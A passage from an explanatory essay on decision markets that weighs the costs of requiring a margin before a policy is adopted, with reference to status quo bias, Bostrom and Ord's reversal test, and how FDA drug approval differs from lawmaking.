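Some economists want to go much further. A report that Philipson co-wrote for a free-market group values a one-year cut in review times at more than $10 trillion, according to Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long*. Philipson says most of the time is spent on trials of effectiveness. But doctors also use the results of those trials to choose drugs, so the time isn't all wasted.

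### The yearly cost of a margin

A similar calculation works for a decision market. Suppose a country considers 100 proposals a year. Their lifetime gains average zero with a standard deviation of $100 million, and price noise has the same standard deviation. A margin of $100 million then blocks 26 proposals a year that would have passed with no margin.

| Proposals that only the margin blocks | Number a year | Total effect if adopted |
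|---|---|---|
| Good | 16 | Gain of $1,102 million |
| Harmful | 10 | Loss of $478 million |
| All | 26 | Gain of $624 million |

The margin prevents $478 million of harm, which the country could cite if it knew which policies were harmful. But it also blocks more than twice as much in benefits, so the net loss is 22% of what the market would have gained without a margin. If supporters can resubmit a good policy and win later, some of those benefits are only delayed.

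Harm that prices miss could change the result. If every adopted policy has a 1-in-400 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster that the welfare measure ignores, each one has an extra expected cost of $25 million. The $100 million margin then leaves the country about $27 million a year better off than no margin, and a $50 million margin leaves it about $175 million better off. But if disasters are more common among policies with large predicted gains, as in the earlier example of exploits, a margin blocks the wrong proposals.

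### Does the status quo deserve special treatment?

People tend to favor whatever is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser asked people to imagine inheriting money and choosing how to invest it. An option became more popular when the question described the money as already invested in it. Similarly, Harvard's health insurance records showed that newly hired staff chose the newer plans more often than long-serving staff did, although everyone could switch each year.

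Some of this inertia is sensible, because switching takes effort and the new option may be unfamiliar. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also point out that people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains and want to justify their past choices. A country could easily choose a high margin for those reasons and describe it as prudent.

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed checking for status quo bias by asking people who think raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who opposes both a higher and a lower fuel tax has to explain why today's rate is about right. If they can't, there is reason to suspect the bias.

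A margin can fail this test. With a margin of one point, a country would reject a road charge with a predicted gain of 0.6 points, but would keep the charge if it already had it. The two decisions can't both be best for welfare unless changing the policy itself reduces welfare.

Changing a policy often does cause losses, and drivers who bought houses far from work would have a fair complaint about the charge. But a transition loss usually happens once, while a policy's gain can last for years. If introducing the charge lowers welfare by one point and the charge then adds 0.6 points a year, the gains exceed the loss in under two years. Spread over ten years, the loss justifies a margin of only 0.1 points on the yearly gain, and no margin if the welfare measure already includes it.

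Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to deal with transition costs. For example, suppose a railway closes and the country introduces a road charge to keep traffic at its old level. When the railway reopens, the country can keep the charge and have less traffic than before, or drop it and return to the old level. Anyone who would now keep the charge evidently thinks that less traffic is better, so if they originally objected to reducing traffic, they probably objected to the change rather than the result.

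Defenders of the status quo can also argue that old institutions contain knowledge that nobody has written down. Edmund Burke made this case in 1790, and G. K. Chesterton later advised reformers not to remove a fence until they knew why someone had built it. This argument is a reason to think that the average proposal does harm, which, under the earlier shrinkage formula, does justify a margin when prices are noisy.

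But the argument is much stronger for some rules than others. A contract law that has survived two centuries of disputes probably contains useful knowledge, while a subsidy lobbyists won last year may contain none. Conditions also change, so a pension age that suited lifespans in 1950 may not suit lifespans today. Inherited knowledge therefore supports requiring a higher margin to replace old, well-tested rules, rather than the same margin for every rule.

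### Where public policies differ from drugs

A drug approval gives doctors and patients an option they can refuse, while a new law usually binds everyone. A country therefore has more reason to fear adopting a bad law than the FDA has to fear approving a bad drug.

Policies are also harder to test than drugs. The FDA can require a trial with thousands of patients before it decides, so the delay at least produces evidence. Requiring a margin doesn't produce any evidence, so a country that wants the benefits of the FDA's caution would also have to run a pilot.

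Health is a narrower goal than national welfare. A trial can miss rare side effects, as happened with Vioxx, but doctors broadly agree on what counts as harm to a patient. People agree much less about what harms a country, so monitoring a policy after adoption would catch less harm than monitoring a drug does.

The lesson about severity also applies differently to decision markets. A drug trial's significance test checks whether a drug has any effect, so the regulator has to consider separately how bad the untreated disease is. In a decision market, the fail price already reflects how bad things would be without the proposal. If a pension fund is about to collapse, the fail price falls, so a rescue that would work has a large predicted gain and can exceed an ordinary margin.

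A lower-bound rule can still make the FDA's mistake. Suppose the rescue has a predicted gain of 5 points with a standard deviation of 4. A rule that demands 95% confidence would reject it because the lower bound on the gain is −1.6 points, even though the fund's collapse could be as hard to undo as draining a wetland. By the same reasoning as for pancreatic cancer, the country should accept less confidence when rejecting a good policy would do much more harm than adopting a bad one.
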